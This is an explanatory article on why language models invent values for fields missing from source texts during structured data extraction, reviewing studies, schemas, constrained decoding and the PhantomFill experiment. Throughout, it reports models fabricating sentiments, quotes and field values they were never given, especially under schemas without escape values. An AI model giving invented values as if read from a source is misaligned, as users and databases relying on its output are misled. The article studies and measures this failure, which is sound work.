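# Why language models invent values for fields missing from a source text, and whether a relevance check before extraction prevents it

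## What counts as inventing a field value?

Structured data extraction is the task of turning free text into records with fixed, named fields. For example, a hospital may want the age and blood pressure from each of ten thousand clinic notes. Many organisations now use large language models for this task, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. When the source text does not contain a requested value, these models often return a plausible one instead of leaving the field blank. The error is hard to spot later because an invented blood pressure looks exactly like a real one in a database.

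### Extraction, schemas and constrained decoding

*What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the extraction set-up to a measuring instrument. The user supplies a document, a short instruction, a description of the fields and sometimes a few worked examples, and the model returns one record, which becomes a row in a table. The model writes the record one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as it writes anything else, and nothing in the procedure forces a value to come from the document. As a result, according to *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), when each request names a single field, as is common, the model produces an answer whether or not the field is clearly present. Results can be very good when the document contains the values. Megahed and colleagues had four reviewers grade the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years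 that two small models extracted from 30 US recall notices, and 98.6% of the 720 ratings were the top mark. However, recall notices normally include all three, so the result is little evidence of how models handle missing fields.

A schema is a machine-readable description of an output's fields and the values each may take. Developers usually write it in JSON Schema, a notation for describing records in the JSON data format. Each field gets a name, a type such as text or integer, and often a plain-language description. An enum is a field whose value must come from a fixed list, and a required field is one the schema does not allow the model to leave out. In JSON Schema, fields are optional unless the developer lists them as required, as the standard's *object* reference page explains, but commercial tools often reverse that default. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation describes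 a Java toolkit that marks every field as required, even those the programmer has marked as not required. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Uses `.optional()` without `.nullable()` which is not supported by the API*, reproduces a warning from OpenAI's toolkit that an optional field must also accept null, the explicit empty value, because the service requires every field to appear.

Constrained decoding lets a model choose only tokens that keep its output valid under the schema. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provider compiles the schema into a grammar, which restricts the permitted tokens at each step. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documentation accordingly tells developers not to worry about a missing required field or an enum value from outside the list. This guarantee covers only the record's form, so a valid record can still be false in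 every field. Whether the restriction makes models more likely to invent values is a separate, empirical question.

### Five things that can happen to a field

Consider an invented clinic note:

> 54-year-old woman, follow-up for hypertension. BP today 148/92. Continue lisinopril, recheck in six weeks.

The schema has three required fields: age (an integer), blood pressure (text) and smoking status (an enum with the options "never", "former" and "current"). All three also accept null, which here means that the source does not state the value. The note gives the age and blood pressure but does not mention smoking, so the correct record is 54, 148/92 and null.

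A required text field rejects null unless the developer has added null to the permitted types. If the smoking field allowed neither null nor another value for missing information, such as "unknown", the model could produce a valid record for this patient only by inventing a smoking status.

With null available, any field can end in one of five ways.

| Outcome | What the note contains | What the model returns |
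|---|---|---|
| Right value | Age 54 | 54 |
| Wrong value | Blood pressure 148/92 | 184/92 |
| Correct null | No smoking status | null |
| Fabrication | No smoking status | "never" |
| Omission | Blood pressure 148/92 | null |

The scheme is older than language models. *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, by Chinchor and Sundheim, sets out the scoring rules for a 1993 competition between extraction systems. The rules use the same five categories under other names (correct, incorrect, noncommittal, spurious and missing), plus a sixth for near matches.

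An invented value is still invented if it happens to be true. The woman in the note may well never have smoked, and a model that always answers "never" will be right about many patients. But the database entry is supposed to record what is in the note, and the note has no information about smoking, so a doctor who relies on the entry is relying on a guess.

### Why fabrication and omission need separate counts

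Ferguson and colleagues built their benchmark from 35 PDF documents and 12,867 hand-checked field values, and the company Contextual AI released it in February 2026. Their scoring software treats a field as *present* if it holds a value, *null* if it is explicitly empty, and *MISSING* if it does not appear in the output. If the reference answer has a value and the model's output lacks the field, the software records an omission. If the reference answer is null and the model returned a value, the software records a hallucination, its term for a fabrication.

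Ferguson and colleagues separate hallucinations from omissions because the risks differ. A hallucination can put false information into whatever uses the data next, while an omission loses true information. In the clinic, a nurse can see that a smoking field is empty and ask the patient. An invented "never" gives nobody a reason to ask, and it may go straight into a calculation of heart-disease risk. Omissions can also do harm, since a lost reading of 148/92 can drop the patient from a list of people with uncontrolled blood pressure. A single accuracy figure cannot show which of these problems a system has. Two systems that each get 90 fields in 100 right have the same accuracy, even if one fabricated ten values and the other omitted ten. The headline results of Ferguson and colleagues are also pass rates that count every failed field the same way, so the distinction matters more in their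 software than in their published scores.

The difference between null and MISSING matters less. According to JSON Schema's *null* page, the two are not equivalent, and an absent field may indicate a formatting fault, but in both cases the model has given no value. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) score an absent field as null in *ExtractBench*, an unrelated benchmark that shares the name. When constrained decoding forces every required field to appear, no required field can be MISSING from a completed record, so an omission can only be a null or another escape value. It therefore makes sense to count any empty field as an omission if the source states the value.

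### Precision, recall and the two error rates

Suppose a model extracts smoking status from 100 notes, of which 60 state it and 40 do not. The presence rate, the share of sources that state the value, is 60%. The counts below are hypothetical.

| | Right value | Wrong or invented value | Null | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note states smoking status | 51 | 3 | 6 | 60 |
| Note does not state it | – | 12 | 28 | 40 |

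Four rates follow from the table.

- **Precision** is the share of returned values that are right: 51 / (51 + 3 + 12) = 77%.
- **Recall** is the share of stated values that the model got right: 51 / 60 = 85%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of unstated values for which the model returned something: 12 / 40 = 30%. This is the fabrication rate.
- **The false-negative rate** is the share of stated values for which the model returned nothing: 6 / 60 = 10%. This is the omission rate.

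The three wrong values lower both precision and recall. *Document Understanding for Healthcare Referrals* (2023) explains why with the case of a system that gives a physician's name in place of a patient's. The system has reported something false, and the true name is still missing. The three wrong values are also the reason recall and the false-negative rate add up to 95% in the example, not 100%.

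Published results often give the false-positive rate in another form. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), a test on handwritten forms, the best model identified 93% of the empty fields as empty, so its false-positive rate was 7%.

Precision depends heavily on the presence rate. If the same model, with the same error rates, processes 1,000 notes of which only 100 state a smoking status, it returns 85 right values and 5 wrong ones for those 100. It also fabricates values for 30% of the other 900, or 270 notes, so its precision falls from 77% to 24%. A precision figure from one set of documents therefore cannot be applied to another without knowing the presence rate in each.

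If we delete the second row of the table, the test contains only notes that state the smoking status. Precision rises to 51 / 54, or 94%, recall stays at 85%, and the false-positive rate becomes undefined (zero divided by zero). A model that fabricated a status for all 40 of the deleted notes would get the same scores as one that fabricated none, so a test made only of answerable fields cannot detect fabrication, however many fields it has. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks for structured output have this gap. That is not true of every extraction benchmark, since both benchmarks named ExtractBench include fields whose correct answer is null. Zhang and colleagues also give credit for a correct null, but they combine it with other results in one overall score, so a reader cannot recover the fabrication rate.

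A test made only of unanswerable fields has the opposite flaw, because a model that always returned null would get a perfect score. Usman's design avoids this by pairing inputs. In one version of a customer-support ticket, the message body reads "call audio not transcribed", so any claim about what the customer said is an invention. The matching version includes the transcript, so the test can also detect values omitted out of excessive caution.

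Chinchor and Sundheim also worried about excessive caution, so they left correct nulls out of scoring. Many of the weaker systems of the time left most fields blank because they could not find anything, and credit for blanks would have inflated their scores. Counting the blanks as correct would have changed the rank of all 17 systems on one test set from the previous year's competition. The worry is sound, but leaving out the 28 correct nulls in the table would make it impossible to calculate the false-positive rate. Reporting both error rates side by side is better because it reveals excessive caution. A system that leaves every field blank has a false-positive rate of 0% but a false-negative rate of 100%.

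### Misreadings and legitimate inferences

Counting invented values assumes that someone can tell whether the source states a value, which is usually easy. If a note records a blood pressure of 148/92 and the model extracts 184/92, the model has misread a value rather than fabricated one. The two errors need different remedies, because a sharper scan or a more careful model may fix a misread digit, but neither can recover a smoking status that the note doesn't contain.

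A value can be fabricated even when it comes from a real phrase in the text. If the note mentioned that the patient's husband smokes and the model returned "current" for the patient's smoking status, the value would be a fabrication because the phrase is about someone else. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem on dense forms, where many dates and amounts share a format and a model can put a plausible value in the wrong field.

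Inferred values are harder to classify. "Quit in 2015" does not contain the word "former", but it settles the question, so "former" is a correct answer. A workable test is whether the value could be false even if the source text is entirely accurate. Megahed and colleagues describe a maintenance report that states that a motor overheated but not why. The correct entry for the cause is "unknown", even though a cooling failure is a reasonable suspicion. In an example from Usman, a support ticket had no transcript but was marked as high priority and listed three earlier contacts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 described the customer as "frustrated". Usman is right to score that answer as a fabrication, even though many people would guess the same, because a calm customer could have produced an identical ticket.

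Some cases depend on convention. Zhang and colleagues treat an unticked box on a form as "false" if its page is in the filing and as null if the page is absent, but another designer could reasonably have chosen differently. Reviewers can also disagree about a blank. In the study by Megahed and colleagues, one recall notice named Peterbilt and Kenworth vehicles and referred readers elsewhere for the list of models. The language model left the "vehicle models" field empty. Three reviewers marked that as incorrect and one as mostly correct, while Megahed and colleagues thought the blank defensible because Peterbilt and Kenworth are brands. Whether it was an omission or a correct null depends on what the person who defined the field meant by "model". This makes measured rates of fabrication and omission uncertain too, though least so where the experimenter removed the information on purpose,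 as in Usman's tickets.

### The relevance gate

A relevance gate checks whether a passage contains the requested information before extraction, and stops the extraction if it does not. Its serious error is the gate miss, in which the gate rejects a passage that does contain the value, so a real value is omitted.

The same four rates apply to such a check, and the 1993 competition, which also scored how well systems separated relevant articles from irrelevant ones, shows why all four are needed. In a sample report that Chinchor and Sundheim print, one system accepted 242 of the 251 relevant articles and 20 of the 31 irrelevant ones. Its recall was 96% and its precision 92%, but its false-positive rate was 65%. Precision stayed high because so few of the articles were irrelevant.

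## How often do models fill in fields the source leaves blank?

On real medical forms, the best models in a study from April 2026 returned a value for 6% to 8% of the blank fields, and the worst did so for 23%. Rates in other studies run from well under 1% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the studies' methods rather than in the models. Some researchers divide the number of invented values by the number of blank fields and others by the number of all fields, and only some tests give the model a way to decline.

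### Rates over blank fields

The most direct measurement comes from South African maternity records, which clinic staff fill in by hand, often in a hurry and outside the printed boxes. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* reports two rounds of tests on them. The first round screened 17 models on just four forms containing simulated data. The best model's 93% comes from this round, in which 12 of the 17 models recognised at least 85% of the blank fields as blank. The second round is better evidence, because it put nine models to work on 49 real forms. (The three Claude models processed only 46, because of limits on image size.)

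| Model | Blank fields given a value | Filled fields extracted correctly (median) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 51% |

The study does not state what share of the fields were blank, but its accuracy figures imply about half. GPT-5.4 got 94% of the blank fields and 76% of the filled ones right, and its overall score of 85% is midway between the two. The same calculation for the other leading models also gives roughly half. The form's sections add up to 194 fields, so about 97 would be blank, and even GPT-5.4 would have invented values for about six of them.

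The right-hand column is needed to spot models that read very little. In the four-form round, the small open model Qwen2-VL-2B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both filled in 13% of the blank fields, but Sonnet got 67% of the filled fields right while Qwen got none of them.

In *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to fill in a 134-item research form for 290 typed notes from an emergency department in Turin. Clinicians found a value for only 3.6% of the 38,860 combinations of note and item. The correct answer for the rest was "unknown", which the form always permitted. The researchers gave the model each item in a separate request that listed the permitted answers.

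Llama gave a concrete value where the right answer was "unknown" in 5.96% of all combinations. Among the combinations where "unknown" was the right answer, its fabrication rate was 6.2%. The two figures are close because nearly all combinations were in this group.

Kaczmarek and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as cautious and biased towards "unknown". There is some support for this in the items that the notes did state, since Llama got only 43% of those right. A small model that can easily answer "unknown" can evidently miss a lot of information that is in the source. However, the published figures do not show how many of the other 57% were "unknown" and how many were wrong values.

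Over the whole form, by contrast, the model answered "unknown" too rarely. It gave a concrete value for at least 7.5% of the combinations, about twice as many as the notes supported. An average note produced about eight invented values and two correct ones. A program that always answered "unknown" would have been right in 96% of cases, against 92% for Llama. Because the presence rate was below 4%, even a 6% fabrication rate meant that at most 21% of the concrete values in the finished records were correct.

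### Rates over all fields

The rate of invented values looks lower when it is calculated over all fields instead of only the blank ones. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, tested seven models on synoptic reports for breast cancer, in which pathologists describe a tumour under standard headings. Their main test of false positives used 864 artificial snippets of text, of which 445 contained a value for the field in question and 419 did not. They report 21 false positives for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is 2.4% of all snippets but 5.0% of those where the model should have returned nothing.

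The count of 21 false positives conflicts with the rest of the article. Hart and Bergamaschi also report that Gemini handled 99.5% of the negative cases correctly (its specificity), which would allow only about two false positives. The overall accuracy of 99.0% they report is also impossible with that count, since 21 errors among 864 cases would alone lower accuracy to 97.6%.

In the one false positive they print, the expected answer was "Score 3", but the only information in the text was that the tumour was malignant. Gemini answered "Cannot be determined" rather than inventing a score, so the example does not help establish how often it invents values. The true rate on these snippets could be 5%, 0.5% or something else.

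Hart and Bergamaschi also had 90 real reports with 6,651 annotated fields, but the annotators marked only fields that were present, so the article acknowledges that a fabrication rate can't be calculated from them. Gemini extracted 87.7% of the values in the real reports correctly, compared with 97.8% in the artificial snippets, and the other models' accuracy fell further. This gap is a reason to distrust the results from the snippets.

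*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate. The study ran MedGemma 3, an open medical model from Google, on the hospital records of 38 patients, who had a median of 279 notes each. The model returned a value where the reference data had none in 13 of 1,063 cases, or 1.2%. Those cases cover all possible combinations of variable and value, including ones that weren't blank, so the rate over blank fields must be higher. If a fifth were blank, for example, it would be about 6%.

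MedGemma, which produced the low figure, also missed many values. It found on average 59% of the values in the reference data, and none for three of the twelve variables compared. The system had to quote the record for each value. This may have discouraged inventions and also led it to omit some real values, but the study did not test that. When the independent reviewers agreed with one another, the reference data matched them only 81% of the time, so a few of the 13 values may be correct.

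In a study of British research funding calls, most of the best system's errors were invented values. Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard (2026), in *Demystifying Funding*, annotated 101 calls for up to six fields each, such as the largest award and the shortest project duration, which gave 489 questions. The best system made 60 errors. In 47 of them it returned a value where the annotators had recorded none, and in only four it omitted a stated value. The 47 cases are 9.6% of all questions, but they would be 19% of the blank fields if half the questions had no answer.

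Thorne and colleagues looked at where the 47 values came from. They found no source in the document for 26 of them. Another 17 were in the document but belonged to a different field, most often the maximum duration in place of the minimum, and the last four came from a summary table or an unrelated passage. Some of these cases are debatable. Some calls invite applicants to bid for "a share of up to" the total fund, which can reasonably be read to mean that the total is the largest possible award, although no single applicant ever gets that much.

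The lowest rate comes from a system in routine use at a German hospital. In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG*, Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen 3.6 35B to search the full records of 99 lymphoma patients for 74 fields each. Physicians checked all 7,326 results. The system left 2,886 fields empty, including 92 for which a value did exist. Of the roughly 2,800 fields that should have been empty, the physicians found only one that the system had filled, a rate of 0.04%.

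That result is impressive but probably too low. The physicians saw the system's answer and its cited passages before judging it, which makes a plausible answer easier to accept than in a blind comparison. A specialist had also refined the field definitions using some patients from the same group. Finally, the count treats a whole table as one field. The rejected treatment timelines contained guessed dates and superfluous rows, which were counted as incorrect values, even though a guessed date is an invented one.

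Some large benchmarks don't measure how often models fill in blank fields. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,777 American government forms and told most of them to return null for anything they could not find. However, they generated the reference answers from the values they had put into the forms, and they report no separate result for absent fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy of 98.0% therefore measures how well it reads values that are present. The benchmark reveals more about the opposite error, leaving out values that are present, because two small models from H2O.ai left 27% and 52% of the fields empty.

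### The results on a common denominator

The table compares the results. The maternity form figures in the "all fields" column are based on an estimate that half the fields were blank. Where the number of blank fields is unknown, the rate over all fields is a minimum for the rate over blank fields.

| Study and model | Material | Share of fields blank | Invented, of all fields | Invented, of blank fields |
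|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çinar-Koraş and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 35B | 99 patient records | 38% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Neuse and colleagues, MedGemma 3 | 38 patient records | unknown | 1.2% | more than 1.2% |
| Hart and Bergamaschi, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 864 artificial snippets | 48% | 2.4% (disputed by other figures) | 5.0% (disputed by other figures) |
| *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, GPT-5.4 | 49 handwritten forms | about 50% | about 3% | 6% |
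| Kaczmarek and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 290 emergency notes | 96% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Thorne and colleagues | 101 funding calls | unknown | 9.6% | more than 9.6% |
| *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 handwritten forms | about 50% | about 12% | 23% |

Llama appears to invent values twice as often as GPT-5.4 when the rate is calculated over all fields, but this difference comes only from including fields that weren't blank. Over blank fields alone, the two models have the same rate. This doesn't show that they are equally good, because one was reading typed notes and the other bad handwriting.

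Some published rates can't be converted in this way. The hallucination rate in *EviBench* (2026), a test on product data, combines answers given where the model should have abstained with wrong values and citations of unavailable sources. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025), a study of licensing documents, reports only precision and recall. Its smallest models had recall of 0.93 to 1.00 but precision of 0.15 to 0.43. The study infers that these models return values even when the information is absent. That is plausible, because a model that always answers will rarely miss a stated value. But misreadings or a low presence rate could also explain the poor precision, so the fabrication rate is unknown.

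### Why the rates differ so much

Rates differ most between tests that let the model decline and tests that do not. All the results in the table come from systems that could leave a field empty or answer "unknown". When Usman required an answer to questions that could not be answered from the input, the rate reached 100% in ten of thirteen models. That figure does not predict the rate for a form that accepts null.

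Instructions can also make models appear to invent values. The prompt for the maternity forms prohibited inferring missing information but required a "0" for an empty box in certain fields, including the method used to estimate the due date, family history of diabetes, and family history of tuberculosis. Those three fields and HIV status at the first visit had the highest fabrication rates, each averaging between 96% and 100% across seven of the models. For HIV status, the template offered "Un-known" as a permitted value.

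The study attributes the due-date result to models mistaking the layout of the boxes for a mark. That may be right, but if the reference data recorded these blanks as null, a model that followed the prompt would have been counted as wrong, and the overall rates of 6% and 8% would be somewhat too high.

The list of permitted answers had less effect on the stronger models. When the researchers removed it from the template, the fabrication rate stayed at 6% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 Mini's rate fell from 17% to 7%, apparently because it had often copied the whole list instead of choosing from it. Copying the list into a blank field counts as a fabrication, but it comes from misunderstanding the template and is weak evidence of a tendency to guess.

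Models invent values for some fields more often than for others. In the funding calls, the errors occurred in pairs of similar fields, where a value for one was available to fill the blank in the other. In the German hospital, they occurred in timelines, which a model has to assemble from many documents and which look incomplete when a date is missing. Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms, which are full of labels, boxes and handwriting. The average rate for a whole form can therefore be low even if a model fills nearly every blank in a few fields.

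The choice of model also matters. The maternity forms show this most clearly because every model had the same task. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented values nearly four times as often as GPT-5.4. The newer models generally did better, but the more expensive ones did not always. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented values slightly more often than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence. Qwen 3.6 had the lowest rate in the table, but it worked inside a system that could search a record repeatedly and had to cite a passage for every value, so the system may explain the low rate.

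### The models of late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a separate fabrication rate for the models of late 2026. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as coding agents, which can inspect a document repeatedly and write programs to process it. Of 100 deliberately difficult artificial documents, Opus 5.5 extracted 61 without any error and GPT-6 Astra 59.

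These scores again mix nulls with all other values. The documents also require a lot of calculation and reading of charts and diagrams, so a model may fail a document without inventing any value. The newer models may well leave blanks alone more reliably than GPT-5.4 did, but showing this would require a test that counts blank fields separately.

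## Does the required output format cause the invention?

A required output format can cause invention, mainly when it leaves the model no way to decline. Usman asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 how people had reacted to a social-media post whose replies were missing. The model invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, but in every trial when it had to fill in a record with required fields and no way to mark information as missing. Most of the other models also invented a reaction in prose, so the format explains much less of their behaviour.

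### How constrained decoding removes an answer

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one token according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, before each draw, the software sets the probability of any token that would make the record invalid to zero, which is called masking. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again.

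Suppose the field is the sentiment of the replies to a post, but the model has no replies to read. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each possible answer is a single token.

| Answer | Model's own probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot be determined" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "mixed" | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| "positive" | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| "negative" | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The schema allows only the last three answers, which had a combined probability of 0.10. Dividing their probabilities by 0.10 makes each answer ten times as likely and leaves their ratios unchanged. The record will contain "mixed" about half the time, or every time if the software always takes the most likely token. Nothing in the record shows that the model had assigned 90% probability to a different answer.

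Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the same step as a formula. If P(s) is the model's probability for a token s, and Z is the total probability of all the permitted tokens, the new probability is

P(s) / Z if the schema permits s, and 0 if it does not.

In the example, Z is 0.10, which means that the model had put most of its probability on forbidden tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that masking distorts the model's output most when Z is small.

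Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the constraint cannot do harm under certain conditions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so masking divides the probability of a permitted answer by the product of the Zs at each step. No Z is larger than 1, so a correct answer that the schema permits cannot become less likely. Suppose the replies had been there, and the model gave 0.80 to the correct label "positive", 0.10 to the other labels and 0.10 to chatty openings such as "Sure". Masking the openings would raise the probability of "positive" to 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89.

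The proof holds only if the schema permits the correct answer. If the correct answer is "cannot be determined" and the schema has no such value, even the best model can't give that answer. In the proof, a correct answer in the wrong format also counts as an error, so the proof doesn't rule out that a constrained model does worse than one that answers freely when a person reads the result.

Adding an escape value to the schema may not be enough, because a model can express doubt in many ways and the schema accepts only one. Suppose the model puts 0.90 of the probability on sentences such as "There are no replies to judge from", 0.02 on the permitted value "insufficient_evidence", 0.05 on "mixed" and 0.03 on "positive". Masking the sentences rescales the last three to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, so the model invents a sentiment 80% of the time even though the schema lets it decline. If the prompt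 includes the schema, the model should put more of the probability of declining on the permitted wording, and the results below suggest that some models do this much better than others.

### The PhantomFill experiment

Usman published PhantomFill in July 2026. It uses 40 artificial social-media posts on subjects such as health claims, parenting and finance. A typical post shows 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not a word of any reply, so any statement about what people said in them is an invention. Thirteen models answered the same question about the same posts in three formats:

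- two to four sentences of prose;
- a schema in which every field accepted an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null;
- a schema with no escape values, which required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

A program scored the records and a language model graded the prose. In a control version, each post came with three replies that agreed with one another.

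The table gives the percentage of trials with a fabrication. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 trials per schema.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
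| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The clearest comparison comes from GPT-5.5, which fabricated in none of the 40 trials with escape values and in all 40 without them, although both schemas asked for JSON. The fabrication therefore came from removing the option to answer honestly, not from requiring JSON. Without that option, GPT-5.5 would report that opinion was "mixed" and list three themes from replies it had not been given. It ran at a high reasoning setting, so it also had room to reason before answering.

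Without escape values, the nine open models (those from Gemma 4 e4B down) all fabricated in 100% of trials. Offering an escape value helped only Gemma 4 26B, which then fabricated in 60% of trials, compared with 88% in prose. The other eight still fabricated in 92% to 100% of trials. The abstract's claim that all nine ignored the escape value is therefore an overstatement for Gemma 4 26B.

Among the three Claude models, Haiku refused to fill in the schema without escape values in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not do so honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53. Sonnet filled in the record nine times out of ten, whether or not it could have declined. A refusal keeps false data out of the database, but a program that expects a record and receives a paragraph will probably report a crash. GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only combination that produced neither fabrications nor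 broken records.

### Enums, text fields and instructions

Usman repeated the test on the 20 customer-support tickets with no call transcript. GPT-5.5 again fabricated values in 0% of trials when it answered in prose, 0% when the schema had escape values and 100% when it didn't. The schema without escape values had three fields. The model invented the customer's sentiment, an enum field, in all 20 tickets and a list of complaints in three of them. It never invented the verbatim quote, because it could write in that text field that no quote was available.

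Even when the schema forbids null, a text field can hold a disclaimer such as "no quote available", but an enum field can't. Whoever uses the data still has to recognise the disclaimer as a blank. According to the abstract, GPT-5.5 quoted customers it had never heard, but these counts contradict that. The headline figure of 100% is the share of records in which GPT-5.5 invented at least one value. It invented values in only 23 of the 60 fields, or 38%, which is the rate to compare with those for blank fields on real forms.

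None of the Claude models invented anything about the customers in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused to fill in the schema that had no escape values in all 20 trials. Opus instead returned a small JSON record of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could still read. When the tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were not due to general caution.

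Sonnet invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials but never that of a customer. Usman suggests that safety training may treat attributing invented words to one person as worse than summarising a crowd. Usman acknowledges that the schema could also be the reason, because the ticket schema asked for a verbatim quote, which makes the invention more obvious. Either way, a model's fabrication rate on one kind of document is a poor guide to its rate on another.

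Instructions against fabrication reduced it in prose but did not help most models when the schema required a value. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when they had no reaction data. In prose, with an earlier wording of the task, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields and no escape values, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Opus mostly avoided fabrication with or without the instruction. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, which the schema did not permit.

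The instruction clearly didn't stop those four models from inventing values, but it may have had a modest effect that the test was too small to detect. Each model had only ten trials, and ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with any true rate above about 72%.

### What happened when software enforced the schema

In all the trials described so far, the schema appeared only in the prompt, so the models could break it, as Haiku did. Masking therefore cannot explain GPT-5.5's 100%. Usman attributes the model's compliance to training that prioritizes following the format over abstaining.

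A separate test applied real constrained decoding to five open models. Without escape values, they fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. With escape values, when the honest answer was among the tokens the software permitted, they fabricated in 100%. They never once used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. They did use it 12 times for a fourth field, which asked how controversial the post was. (The text gives a total of 203 trials, but five models with 40 trials each make 200.)

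Usman concludes that these models notice the escape value and choose not to use it when that would mean giving up an answer. That is a lot to infer from 12 cases, nine from Qwen 2.5 and three from Llama 3.1. The other three models never used the escape value. A simpler reading is that the models had little uncertainty to express, since all five had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their unconstrained prose answers. The test does show that offering an escape value is not enough to stop such models from inventing values. It can't show how enforcing a format affects a model that would otherwise decline to answer, because it included no such model.

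Haiku and Opus ran without schema enforcement, so they could refuse in prose. With enforcement, each would have to choose a sentiment from the list. Their low invention rates may therefore not carry over to services that guarantee a valid record.

### How much of the invention the format explains

Usman mainly claims that requiring models to fill in a form causes them to hallucinate. The evidence is very strong for GPT-5.5. But the nine open models already had an average fabrication rate of 91% when they answered in prose, compared with 100% when fields were required, so the format added at most nine percentage points.

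The 95% confidence intervals for prose and for the schema without escape values are clearly separate in only three of the thirteen models. With the schema, the rate of invention rose in GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 e4B, and fell in Haiku because the model refused. The intervals for Mistral 7B and Opus just touch. A model that already invents an answer in every prose trial can't do so more often with the schema, so a question on which the small models invented answers less often in prose might reveal a larger effect.

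The prose figures are also less certain than the others, because a language model graded them. A second model from a different family agreed with its grades 93% of the time, but much of that agreement could arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was a moderate 0.61. An error of a few points could matter for a model that went from 92% to 100%, but not for GPT-5.5, which went from 2% to 100%.

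The results may also not extend to other documents and models. The posts and tickets are artificial and in English. Real documents usually contain some of the requested values, but these contained almost none. Usman ran the commercial models through command-line tools that may add hidden instructions. The study has a single author and covers two kinds of document. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

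*Padding to k* (Paudel, 2026) also supports the basic finding. Paudel gave open models an email containing a single request and asked them to list all the requests. When the schema in the prompt set a minimum of three items, the models padded the list, mostly with real text from the email, such as the sign-off, which became an invented request when listed as one. Paudel's controls strengthen the causal case. A minimum had no effect when the document already contained enough items, and a stated maximum barely changed the number of surplus items. The padding therefore came from slots that the document could not fill, not from the mention of a number.

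OpenAI likewise warns in its documentation that the model will always try to follow the schema and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI recommends telling the model in the prompt what to return in that case, such as empty values. A similar instruction failed with GPT-5.5 in Usman's test, but the schema there didn't allow any output that would have followed the instruction.

### Schemas with no honest answer

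A model may invent a value because the schema has no way to mark a field as missing, or it may invent one even when the schema has that option. These two faults need different remedies, and a list of wrong records isn't enough to distinguish them.

The first is a design error, and sometimes a deliberate choice. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, instructed models to fill any missing required field with a default. If the field was an enum with no default, they had to use the first value in the list. In the clinic example, where the first option is "never", a model following this rule would record every patient of unknown smoking status as a non-smoker. For text fields the default was "#", which a reader can recognise as a placeholder.

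The error is also easy to make by accident. OpenAI's documentation illustrates a required field that can accept null with a temperature unit whose type may be text or null but whose enum lists only "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must satisfy both conditions, so null is invalid unless the enum also lists it. OpenAI's software may accept null anyway, but a developer who copies this pattern elsewhere could prevent the model from returning null for a missing value while believing that the schema allows it.

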